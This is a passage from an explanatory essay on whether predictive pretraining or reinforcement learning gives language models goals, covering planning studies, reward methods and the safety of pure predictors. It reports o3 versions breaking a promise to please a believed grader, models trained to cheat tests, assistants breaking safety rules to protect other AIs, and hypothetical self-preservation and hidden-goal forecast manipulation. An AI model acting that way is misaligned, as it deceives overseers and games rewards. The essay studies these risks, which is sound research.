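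*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduced the failure on graphs of various sizes. The most thorough reply, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), found that small changes to the task allow ordinary next-token training to succeed, such as mixing arms of different lengths or sometimes asking for a point partway along an arm instead of its end. Training on branching trees also helped models find paths on graphs that had no branches.

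All these changes give the model easier versions of the same problem, so it can learn to work back one step before working back four. Most of the changes leave the lookup shortcut available, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. Frydenlund also found models that had identified the right arm but could not reconstruct it, and concluded that the difficulty is more in piecing the arm together than in planning.

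Frydenlund's methods stopped working as the graphs grew, so they don't show that next-token prediction can teach long searches. But they do weaken the case against training on ordinary text. Much of the trouble came from the original task's lack of variety. Its problems were all equally hard, whereas a large corpus contains easy and hard problems of the same kind.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far models can get without that help. They trained models, each on problems of a single depth, and required them to answer without writing any reasoning. They counted a depth as solved if the model did detectably better than chance. A small transformer solved problems three steps deep, and GPT-4o reached five steps after further training on the task. GPT-5.4, which they could only prompt with examples, reached seven.

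Models that learned a method on five-step problems could use it on problems of up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps learned nothing. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward search, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. The models could therefore carry out longer searches than they could discover from the final answers alone.

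Other researchers changed what the model has to predict:

- Teoh and colleagues, whose method also trains a model to predict its own next internal state, solved close to 100 percent of the path problems at every size they tried.
- *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, another 2025 paper, trained models on the order in which later tokens appear. Its method was the only one tested that got every answer right with five arms of five points.
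- In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), a small model trained to predict two tokens ahead learned to reason backwards from the goal.
- Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, had models run several steps ahead internally before choosing certain tokens. This beat their baselines on mazes, Sudoku and a logical reasoning test.

None of these methods lets the model influence its later inputs. The path-finding failure comes from scoring the model on one token at a time while showing it the true earlier tokens. Researchers can change that without letting the model act, so the failure is weak evidence that learning to plan requires action.

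Released models can plan ahead in ordinary writing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku internally represented possible rhyme words before it began the second line of a couplet, then wrote a line that led to one of them. The model had also been post-trained, so the finding doesn't show that pretraining alone taught it to plan this way.

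### Knowing and doing

A model can also have the right information and still choose badly. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal on a small grid. At each step, it saw the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and chose a direction.

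The researchers trained small networks to read the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity. From its choices, they also estimated how much value it placed on being in each situation. The belief-action gap is the value that the model loses by not taking the best action according to its own beliefs:

$$R = \max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(s, a')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(s, a)\big]$$

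Here $q$ is the probability the model assigns to each situation $s$, and $g(s,a)$ is the estimated value of where action $a$ leads from $s$. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the door being open. Going right is worth 5 if the door is open and 0 if it is shut, while going up is worth 1 if it is open and 3 if it is shut. On average, going right is worth 4 and going up is worth 1.4, so a model that goes up has a gap of 2.6.

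Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned. Reasoning seems to have helped the model use information it already had, since its beliefs hadn't become more accurate. In situations that the small networks hadn't seen in training, they could read the model's exact position 35 percent of the time before it reasoned and only 13 percent of the time afterwards.

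The model's answers to direct questions also showed that it could describe its situation correctly and still choose a bad action. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but chose to walk into it. In another part of the study, the model's preferred action changed from good to bad 161 times during its reasoning. In 66 of these cases, all six of its reports about the current situation remained correct.

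The measurements of the gap are less reliable than these direct reports. The estimated values predicted only 29 percent of the model's actions before reasoning and 45 percent afterwards, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four directions. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the model's preferences.

Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to close the gap completely, because gpt-oss-20b still showed the gap after being trained this way to reason step by step. To measure how much the training helps, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it. Thomas Schmied and colleagues did this with simple games of choice in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* and found that reinforcement learning on a model's own written reasoning narrowed the gap.

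The gap is less surprising in a system trained to predict people, because what people usually do may not be the best choice. But the gap persists after reinforcement learning, so pretraining may not be its only cause.

Observation can teach a model a good deal about acting. From records of other people's actions and their results, the model can learn how to run an experiment, how to use the result and how to plan at least a few steps ahead. The abilities that remain weak are mostly those that depend on facts about the model itself, such as which mistakes it tends to make and which of its statements were guesses. People wrote most of the corpus before the model existed, so the corpus contains little information about either.

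## What does reinforcement learning on tasks add?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks itself and its training depends on the results, so it gets information about its own mistakes. What else reinforcement learning adds depends on the task, because some tasks give the model much more influence than others over what it reads next.

Suppose a model answers each question with a single token, "yes" or "no", and gets a reward of 1 if the answer is correct. The answer ends the episode and doesn't affect which question comes next.

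Now let the model reason in writing first. If $s_t$ is everything it has read and written so far and $a_t$ is the token it writes next, its next input is

$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t)$$

The only new text is what the model itself writes. If the task is to add up the primes below 20, listing them gets no reward, but the list becomes part of the model's input and makes the right total easier to find.

With a tool such as a command line, $a_t$ can be a whole command, and the next input also contains a response $o_t$ that the model didn't write:

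$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_t), \qquad o_t \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

If the model deletes a file, a later command that needs it will fail. The model can also discover things that were in neither its prompt nor its weights, such as a file's contents.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common training method for all of these tasks. The model attempts the same prompt several times, and the software compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. In the simplest version, the software raises the probability of every token in the better attempts and lowers it for the others, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

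### Is a single answer a bandit problem?

In a bandit problem, choices earn rewards but leave the situation unchanged. Butlin holds that systems for solving such problems generally aren't agents, because their choices have no effect on later inputs that they could exploit. The model that answers "yes" or "no" likewise gets a reward but can't learn to do anything for the sake of a later step.

Written reasoning is harder to classify. If the whole response counts as one action, the episode has one step and is still a bandit problem. If each token counts as an action, the episode may have thousands of steps, and each step changes the input to the next.

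Butlin's view of another method, Monte Carlo control, supports counting tokens as actions. A system using this method plays through many episodes, records the total reward that followed each action in each state, and then chooses the actions with the higher averages. It never represents which state an action leads to, but Butlin still considers the method sufficient for agency, because where an action leads affects the reward that follows and so what the system learns. GRPO treats tokens in much the same way. A model trained with it comes to write down intermediate results more often because the answers that follow them are more often right.

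A model trained on long reasoning therefore seems to pass Butlin's test, even though it influences only its own notes. Butlin also thinks that reinforcement learners become agents gradually, as reinforcement learning explains more of their outputs. On that view, an assistant could be an agent in the habits it acquired from reinforcement learning, even if pretraining still explains most of its sentences.

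### Rewards for thinking about a fixed text

Developers can also apply reinforcement learning to ordinary text, because every position in a text has a right answer. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) do this in a method called reinforcement pre-training. The model reads the beginning of a text, reasons in writing about what might come next, and then predicts the continuation. It earns a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the actual continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and the GRPO algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the weights.

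They started with a model of 14 billion weights that could already reason step by step, and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. They used a smaller model to select the tokens that were hard to predict, since many tokens can be predicted without reasoning. The table gives the percentage of tokens that the model predicted correctly in problems held back from training.

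| | Easier tokens | Medium | Harder tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, predicting directly | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After reinforcement pre-training, reasoning first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Reasoning made the original model's predictions far worse, but after training, predictions made with reasoning were better than direct ones. The trained model was about as accurate as a 32-billion-weight model that predicted directly. On separate problems with checkable answers, it scored 58.3 percent after further reinforcement learning, while the original model scored 52.7 percent after the same training.

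Another version of the model continued with ordinary next-token prediction on the same mathematics text. Its score on the separate problems fell from 51.2 to 10.7 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 13.0. This is a poor test of ordinary prediction, because the published solutions don't include the long reasoning the model had learned to do, and training on them probably suppressed that reasoning.

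A reward for correct guesses doesn't teach accurate probabilities, so Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use one based on log loss. The model writes a thought $c$ and then assigns a probability to the true next token $x_t$. Its reward is

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the preceding text, and $\bar p$ is the prediction of a slightly older copy of the model that isn't given the thought. Suppose the copy gives "dawn" a probability of 0.10 in the ferry sentence. A thought about sailing times that raises this to 0.25 gets a reward of 0.92, and one that lowers it to 0.05 gets −0.69. On average, the reward equals the reduction in log loss from having the thought. The copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the current model after each update, because a frozen copy would soon be out of date and a copy with no lag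 would leave almost no difference to reward.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied this to a 1.7-billion-weight model that had only been pretrained, and compared it with further ordinary pretraining on the same text. They averaged the scores over tests in mathematics and science.

| | Mathematics | Science | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.4 | 34.5 | 30.3 |
| More next-token prediction | 30.8 | 32.0 | 30.9 |
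| RLP | 31.7 | 39.7 | 36.0 |

In mathematics, ordinary prediction produced most of the improvement that RLP did. The main difference was in science, where more prediction lowered the score and RLP raised it. After both models had the same post-training, RLP still led overall, 42.5 to 39.9. RLP also raised the overall score of a 12-billion-weight model from 42.8 to 61.3, although that model got worse at one set of competition problems.

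In both methods, the corpus is as fixed as it is in pretraining. The model can change only its own notes, and it is rewarded for notes that improve its predictions. A model can therefore learn to reason more usefully without influencing the outside world. By Butlin's test, its note-taking might count as action, but the notes serve only to make its predictions accurate, and the model cannot change how the text continues.

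### Why a mark for the right answer can be enough

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) explains how training with reward can succeed where next-token prediction on the same examples fails. The main task is parity, in which the model receives a list of 1s and −1s and has to give their product. For 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, the answer is −1. Some training examples contain only the answer, while others show the running products 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, the last of which is the answer.

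The working is easy to learn because each step is one multiplication, but the bare answer is extremely hard to learn because changing any one number reverses it, so knowing all but one doesn't help. After some pretraining, the model produces correct working about as often as the examples do, and otherwise guesses the answer. If a share $p$ of the examples show working, the model's answer is right with probability $p + (1-p)/2$. Log loss keeps the model at this mixture, as it did for the predictor choosing between A and B.

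The model does even worse if it always writes its most probable token. It starts with the first number in the list, because all the worked examples start this way and half of the bare answers happen to match. It then has to stop or continue. The probability of continuing, given this first token, is

$$\frac{p}{(1+p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This is more than one half only if $p$ is above one third. At $p = 0.25$ it is 0.4, so the model stops after the first number and gives that as its answer, which is right half the time. Transformers had the same threshold. With 50 numbers and $p = 0.25$, their accuracy was still at chance after about ten million examples.

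Reinforcement learning changes the mixture of worked answers and guesses. In the simplest version, the model generates answers and then trains by next-token prediction on only the correct ones. All the worked answers are correct but only half of the guesses are, so each round raises the share of worked answers from $p$ to $2p/(1+p)$, which doubles the odds of a worked answer. The share passes one third after one round if it starts at 0.25 (reaching 0.40), and after four rounds if it starts at 0.05 (reaching 0.10, 0.17, 0.30 and then 0.46). Once the share is above one third, the model always shows its working and always gets the right answer.

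Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simpler model, a chain of linear predictors. The amount of training needed stays manageable if worked examples don't become exponentially rarer as the lists get longer. The predictor in this case had learned the method, but used it only as often as it appeared in the examples.

### New abilities, or old ones used more often?

Yang Yue and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about language models in 2025 and started a dispute that continues. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when allowed many attempts. This evidence suggests that the training made good answers more frequent without extending the range of problems the models could solve.

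An invented example shows how both results can hold. A model solves one problem in 5 percent of its attempts and another in 2 percent. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90 percent of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 3.5 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly have solved both.

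*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a later study of models' internal features, also favours this view. It found that reinforcement learning changed these features slightly and gradually, mainly those in late layers and those related to formatting. Adjusting those features directly recovered about 80 percent of the improvement. The paper also cites evidence against this view. Wen and colleagues found that rewards for checkable answers do encourage correct reasoning, and Liu and colleagues found that prolonged training can extend the range of problems a model solves.

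What reinforcement learning adds may depend on how often a new action succeeds during training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), simulated agents had to learn to switch to a different action after their usual one failed. They learned the new action and generalised it when the number of groups of attempts containing a success with it was above a threshold. Below that threshold, training strengthened the old habit.

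If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds with the new action, 10,000 groups of eight will include about 80 groups with a success. If one in 100,000 succeeds, there will probably be one such group or none. In that case, a longer run could discover the new action where a shorter one appeared only to sharpen existing behavior. The study covers only one type of conflict between habits and one family of training methods.

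Part of the dispute is about what counts as having an ability. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply five-digit numbers, with the intermediate steps shown in a quarter of the examples. When the models always chose their most probable token, their accuracy rose from close to zero before reinforcement learning to close to 100 percent afterwards, so by that measure the ability was new. But in some runs, the models were already right about a quarter of the time before reinforcement learning when they sampled tokens according to their probabilities. In the hardest version, with seven-digit numbers and steps shown in a tenth of the examples, the models never learned to produce the steps in the first place, so reinforcement learning had none to reinforce.

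Tsilivis and colleagues' experiment on school mathematics is less clear-cut. They first trained a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion weights on examples, only 5 percent of which showed working. With reinforcement learning, it quickly matched a model trained only on examples that showed working. It then continued to improve, and its answers stopped resembling the examples. The researchers suspect that by then it was drawing on its original pretraining.

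Like evolution in Turner's model, reinforcement learning starts from things the learner can already do, and varied pretraining supplies many of them. But reinforcement learning can also go beyond them. When training makes one step more common, sequences that begin with that step also become more common, including some that the original model may almost never have produced.

### Learning from the environment's responses

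Reinforcement pre-training and RLP give a model a reward but no influence on the outside world. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, letting a model act and learn from the results without any reward.

The experiment began with records of experts doing tasks such as using websites. At each point in a record, the model proposed several actions other than the expert's, and the software carried them out and saved the results. For example, a model booking a flight might enter an invalid date and get an error message.

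They tried two ways of using these results. In one, the model learned through ordinary next-token prediction to predict the result of each action, then trained on the expert's choices. In the other, it compared its own actions and their results with the expert's action, wrote an explanation of why the expert's was better, and trained on the explanation. Both methods consistently outperformed plain imitation across eight environments, could match it with half the expert data or less, and gave later reinforcement learning a better starting point.

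Early experience would also correct the model that imitated the expert with the two boxes, because training on the results of its own guesses would teach it to expect a frog half the time. The model still wouldn't meet Butlin's second condition. Its training uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, but not to increase any reward over an episode.

Learning to predict the results of actions can help a model even when a different agent took those actions. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) used 50,000 records of DeepSeek-V3.2 working at a computer's command line. Developers usually train only on the commands in such records and exclude the computer's replies from the loss, since an agent never has to write them. The researchers included both in the loss, then gave each model the same reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of 89 command-line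 tasks that each model solved.

| Stage | Trained on | 4B model, one attempt | 8B model, one attempt | 8B model, sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Commands only | 4.5 | 9.2 | 24.7 |
| | Commands and replies | 4.4 | 7.9 | 22.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | Commands only | 5.6 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| | Commands and replies | 7.2 | 11.0 | 27.0 |

Learning to predict the replies gave no clear advantage until the models were trained with reinforcement learning. The larger model trained only on commands then did better with a single attempt but slightly worse with sixteen, the pattern that Yue and colleagues described. The larger model trained on both commands and replies improved in both cases, and solved three tasks that none of the models had solved before reinforcement learning. The differences are only a few percentage points on a small set of tasks,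 so the experiment needs repeating.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues found that training on commands alone made the model worse at predicting the computer's replies than it had been before. Training on both commands and replies preserved that ability, and the model kept trying a wider range of commands during reinforcement learning. Models that learned the replies first and then the commands lost most of the benefit. Pretraining on text that records actions and results could therefore give a model knowledge that makes little difference until the model has to act, and that later training on actions alone can erase.

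### What the model learns to aim for

Reinforcement learning can also spread characteristics that nobody meant to reward. In the parity experiment, the reward was for correct answers, but the answers also became longer. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Its part for selection is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

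In the simplest case, $w$ is an answer's reward and $z$ is the trait, here 1 for a worked answer and 0 for a guess. Bars denote averages, and the covariance measures how much the trait and the reward vary together. If a quarter of the answers are worked, the average reward is 0.625 and the covariance is 0.094. The share of worked answers should then rise by 0.15, from 0.25 to 0.40, as before.

A trait can spread in this way whether it causes success or only accompanies it. Soubki and colleagues found that their version of the equation closely tracked changes in language models trained with GRPO, and they warn that undesirable traits could spread unnoticed. Under the equation, reinforcement learning also looks more like natural selection than pretraining does, because a model's answers compete and the successful ones become more common. Dalla Riva, who holds that selection proper happens between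 finished models, calls post-training an "ecology-injection mechanism".

One trait that might spread is attention to whatever produces the reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model whose goal is to please the grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

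The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other swapped those preferences. They used documents because a model might disbelieve such a claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

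They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Later in the run | 87% | 9% |

The grader's preferences influenced the later version much more than the earlier one. They also had more influence on its choice of programming style in 14 coding tests, while its preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average effect of beliefs about the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

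The models learned about the grader through next-token prediction on the invented documents, and the amount of earlier reinforcement learning affected how much they acted on that knowledge. This fits the idea that a model gets beliefs from prediction and learns to use them through reward. But both versions of o3 had had some reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how a model with only pretraining would behave.

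Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. It differs from o3 in too many ways for the comparison to show why the results differed.

### Does variety favour seeking reward?

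Small models that learn by prediction are more likely to learn a general rule, rather than memorise answers, when their training tasks are more varied. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy model of reinforcement learning, hypothesises that more diverse training similarly makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either through a habit that works only there or by working out what the grader rewards, which works everywhere. At first, each local habit is 10,000 times as common as the general strategy. Training lasts 16 rounds, split evenly among the environments, and each round doubles the frequency of every strategy that works in that round's environment. With two environments, each habit doubles 8 times and the general strategy doubles 16 times, so each habit is still about 39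 times as common. With eight environments, each habit doubles only twice while the general strategy still doubles 16 times, which makes it about 1.6 times as common as each habit.

In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still win if training is diverse enough. The boundary between winning and losing is nearly a straight line when initial frequency and training diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning, which could help test such hypotheses.

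The argument assumes that a strategy learned in one environment carries over to others. It also isn't specific to reward-seeking, since checking one's work is useful almost everywhere too. Højmark and colleagues' results on o3 are compatible with the hypothesis but don't test it, because they compare amounts of training rather than degrees of variety.

More variety might not remove reward-seeking once a model has it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model gets as much reward for correctly predicting what its grader wants as for sharing its developers' aims, so training doesn't favour either kind of model. In pretraining, a model that fails to distinguish two states of the world can have a higher loss when a new kind of text is added. New tasks can expose a reward-seeker only if the grader rewards something other than what the developers want, and then the reward-seeker gets more reward.

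So variety and influence can each be present without the other, and they may strengthen each other. Reinforcement learning with tools combines them, but its tasks are far less varied than text. For example, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues used 2,392 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning.

| Setting | Variety | Influence on later inputs | Credit for that influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Very high: text of almost every kind | None | None |
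| Single-answer tasks | Moderate: many problems, mostly with checkable answers | None for a one-token answer; otherwise the model's own working | Yes, if there is working |
| Tool use | Moderate: mainly software, websites and similar tasks | The model's working, plus replies and changes in the environment, until the episode ends | Yes, within the episode |
| Animal life | High, but usually within one habitat | Much of what the animal meets next, throughout its life | Yes, through learning and natural selection |

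## Is a model trained only to predict safer for that reason?

A model trained only to predict is safer in one respect. Its training never rewards it for changing the world, so that training is less likely to give it aims of its own than reinforcement learning would be. But it can copy the aims of the people who wrote its training text, its forecasts can cause what they predict, and anyone with access to it can build an agent around it.

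The argument for its safety has three steps:

1. Training on existing text never rewards an output for its effect on later inputs.
2. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the model to steer the world.
3. A pure predictor therefore has no motive for the behaviour people fear most, such as deceiving its developers, gaining power or resisting shutdown.

The third step depends on where such behaviour comes from. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, predicts that AI agents will protect themselves mainly because survival is useful for almost any other goal. An AI can't win a chess game or run a company after someone switches it off. By this reasoning, a system with no goals in the world would have no such reason to protect itself.

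The first step is true of pretraining on a fixed corpus. It would become false if developers released several versions and kept the one whose forecasts turned out most accurate. That selection would be an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

### Designing a predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would answer questions with probabilities and pursue no goals. The paper calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained with log loss has no such preference, but it would have one if its developers gave double weight to one class. By this definition, a language model that has only been pretrained isn't goal-directed.

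*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version developed at Bengio's organisation, LawZero. It requires training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that the results of using a prediction must not influence which predictor the training produces. So developers can't reward good outcomes or choose between saved versions by their accuracy after release. The predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. A separate program that people can inspect withholds any answer that would, by the predictor's estimate, raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

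Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

The predictors that training could start from can be sorted into groups with nearly the same loss. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in a group. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each group and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the probability is no more than one in a million.

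These numbers are invented, and nobody can directly compute the real ones. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on the reasons to think $C$ and $R$ are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error, and errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

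They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But in the most worrying case the errors would not be independent, because a single hidden aim could cause all 10,000. They answer that consequence-invariant training contains no signal favouring such an aim. This is a good reason to expect $C$ to be small, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet established that $R$ is small for any specific scenario.

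### Indifference by default

*FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, a post by porby on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about ordinary language models. A goal-agnostic system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, and a random sample of its behaviour is extremely unlikely to be that of a dangerous optimiser.

In the comments on the *FAQ*, porby explains "unconditional" with an example about food. Someone values bread at −1, cheese at 100 and garlic at 1,000. Given a choice between cheese and garlic bread, they choose the garlic bread, worth 999, but still dislike bread. The dislike is unconditional because it persists when something else outweighs it. An ideal predictor has no such persistent likes or dislikes about the world, and any preference its output expresses comes from the prompt.

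The *FAQ* illustrates the definition with a machine that has a two-way switch. In one position the machine does nothing, and in the other it does as much harm as it can. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preference, but it is obviously dangerous. A language model's prompt is like a switch with perhaps $10^{500}$ positions, only one of which produces the harmful machine. On this view, varied training text makes a model safer because each dangerous kind of behaviour becomes a smaller share of what the model can produce.

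Counting positions is more reassuring about accidents than about deliberate use, because people don't choose prompts at random. The *FAQ* accepts that a strong predictor prompted to produce only catastrophic sequences would cause a catastrophe. In the comments, porby put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30 percent and attributed 75 to 80 percent of that risk to misuse.

Goal agnosticism might also give researchers' tools for examining models a better chance of working on very capable ones. A system with goals might make its internal activity harder to read so that nobody discovers those goals, but a goal-agnostic system has no reason to.

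But a system that wants nothing also doesn't want to be careful. One commenter imagined an AI that is far better than people at inventing nanotechnology but only slightly better at checking its own work. It has no desire to think for longer, so it causes a disaster that it could have foreseen if it had. porby agreed that this could happen and classed it as accidental misuse by people.

### Copying people who have goals

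The most direct objection is to the third step. Training rewards a model for predicting people, who try to steer the world all the time. A model can therefore learn to write what someone with a goal would write, even though training doesn't reward it for steering the world itself.

*Simulators*, an influential 2022 essay by a writer known as janus, distinguishes a model from the characters it simulates. It compares the model to the laws of physics, which have no goals but determine how agents behave. The characters can have goals. If a prompt contains the opening moves of a game between two chess champions, a good predictor will continue with moves meant to win. The *FAQ* agrees that a simulated champion has preferences about the board, but maintains that the model does not.

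*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that even when the prompt doesn't state a goal, a model may infer that a certain type of person would have one, and then write what that person would write in pursuit of it. Some of these characters, in an AI's position, would try to preserve themselves or deceive their users. Imitation also wouldn't necessarily limit the model to human ability, because the model combines the knowledge of a huge number of writers, and its developers can run many copies at once, each working much faster than a person.

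A model may have to predict AIs as well as people. Evan Hubinger and colleagues warn in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that a model asked for a document from the future might predict what a dangerous AI would write.

*AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives could explain some misbehaviour that doesn't help with the user's task, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems. But the assistants that misbehave this way have also been post-trained.

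Bengio and colleagues share this concern, so they don't consider ordinary pretraining safe just because its outputs have no consequences. They want to change the data as well. Suppose a story contains the line "I won't let them switch me off." Their system would record that a particular character said this in a particular story. The predictor would have to explain why the line was written instead of learning to continue it. It would also estimate separately whether the claims people make are true. The whole corpus would have to be converted this way, and the paper gives requirements for the conversion but not yet a finished method.

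The distinction between model and character still matters in practice. A different prompt should remove a harmful goal that belongs to a character, and the model has no reason to preserve it, whereas a goal in the weights would reappear across prompts. The difference is smaller for agents that keep notes, because a character could write its goal into notes that become part of its later prompts.

### Forecasts that come true because people read them

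Prediction can also do harm without any motive, even a copied one. Suppose savers trust a published forecast of the chance that their bank will fail this year. If the forecast is below 30 percent, they leave their money in the bank, and it has a 5 percent chance of failing. If the forecast is 30 percent or higher, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure is 99 percent.

| Published chance of failure | What savers do | Actual chance of failure | Average log loss |
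|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Stay | 5% | 0.20 |
| 20% | Stay | 5% | 0.29 |
| 50% | Withdraw | 99% | 0.69 |
| 99% | Withdraw | 99% | 0.06 |

Two of these forecasts, 5 percent and 99 percent, are self-consistent because each is exactly right once people have read it. The 99 percent forecast has the lower loss because it causes a bank run, which makes the outcome easier to predict, as exaggeration did with the biased coin. Training on a fixed corpus doesn't reward a model for causing the run, but the model still has to give a forecast, and accuracy alone can't rule out 99 percent. The bank can therefore fail because of the forecast even if all three steps of the argument are correct.

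One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, an idea for which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites Hubinger and colleagues. This removes the circularity, but the answer may not be safe to publish. If rumours alone would give the bank a 40 percent chance of failing, the correct answer is 40 percent, and publishing it would start the run. The paper therefore suggests having a second copy of the system assess whether releasing the answer would cause harm.

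Bengio and colleagues instead have the predictor estimate what would happen if each possible forecast were published. A separate program then chooses among the self-consistent forecasts by a rule that people have checked, such as picking the one with the lowest risk of harm. In this case it would publish 5 percent. If no forecast is self-consistent, the program can choose the one that comes closest.

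They also show how a predictor with a hidden goal could exploit this freedom. In their example, a number goes up or down by 1 at each step. If the predictor publishes a probability between 25 and 75 percent that the number will go up, that becomes the true probability. A predictor that favoured the number 5 could publish 75 percent whenever the number was below 5 and 25 percent whenever it was above. The number would drift towards 5, and every forecast would be accurate.

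A consequence-invariant predictor couldn't do this. It has to treat up and down as mirror images around zero, so if it publishes 75 percent at 3, it must publish 25 percent at −3. The predictor that favours 5 breaks this rule because it publishes 75 percent at both. The rule still allows a predictor to push the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues also require this symmetry only of the training process, since a partly trained predictor will almost certainly violate it.

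### How little it takes to make an agent

People rarely use a predictor on its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a simple way to make even Scientist AI into an agent without changing its weights. A program asks it what someone pursuing a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next question and repeats. The paper proposes using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, but says that technical safeguards can't prevent misuse without laws and treaties.

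A little further training can also put goals into the weights. Reinforcement learning can be brief compared with pretraining, as it was for DeepSeek R1, because pretraining already teaches most of what an agent needs to know about language, code and people. This objection is compatible with all three steps, but it limits how long their conclusion remains useful.

The *FAQ* replies that people have a reason not to turn a predictor into a relentless optimiser. Goals are hard to describe precisely, and a strong optimiser will exploit whatever the description leaves out, so its owner often gets something useless. A predictor can use its knowledge of people to fill in what they meant. This is a fair point about failures that hurt the owner, but some failures hurt other people instead. One commenter gave the example of a trading firm whose AI discovers insider trading. If the AI avoids detection,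 the firm profits and other investors lose money.

### Abilities without a standing goal

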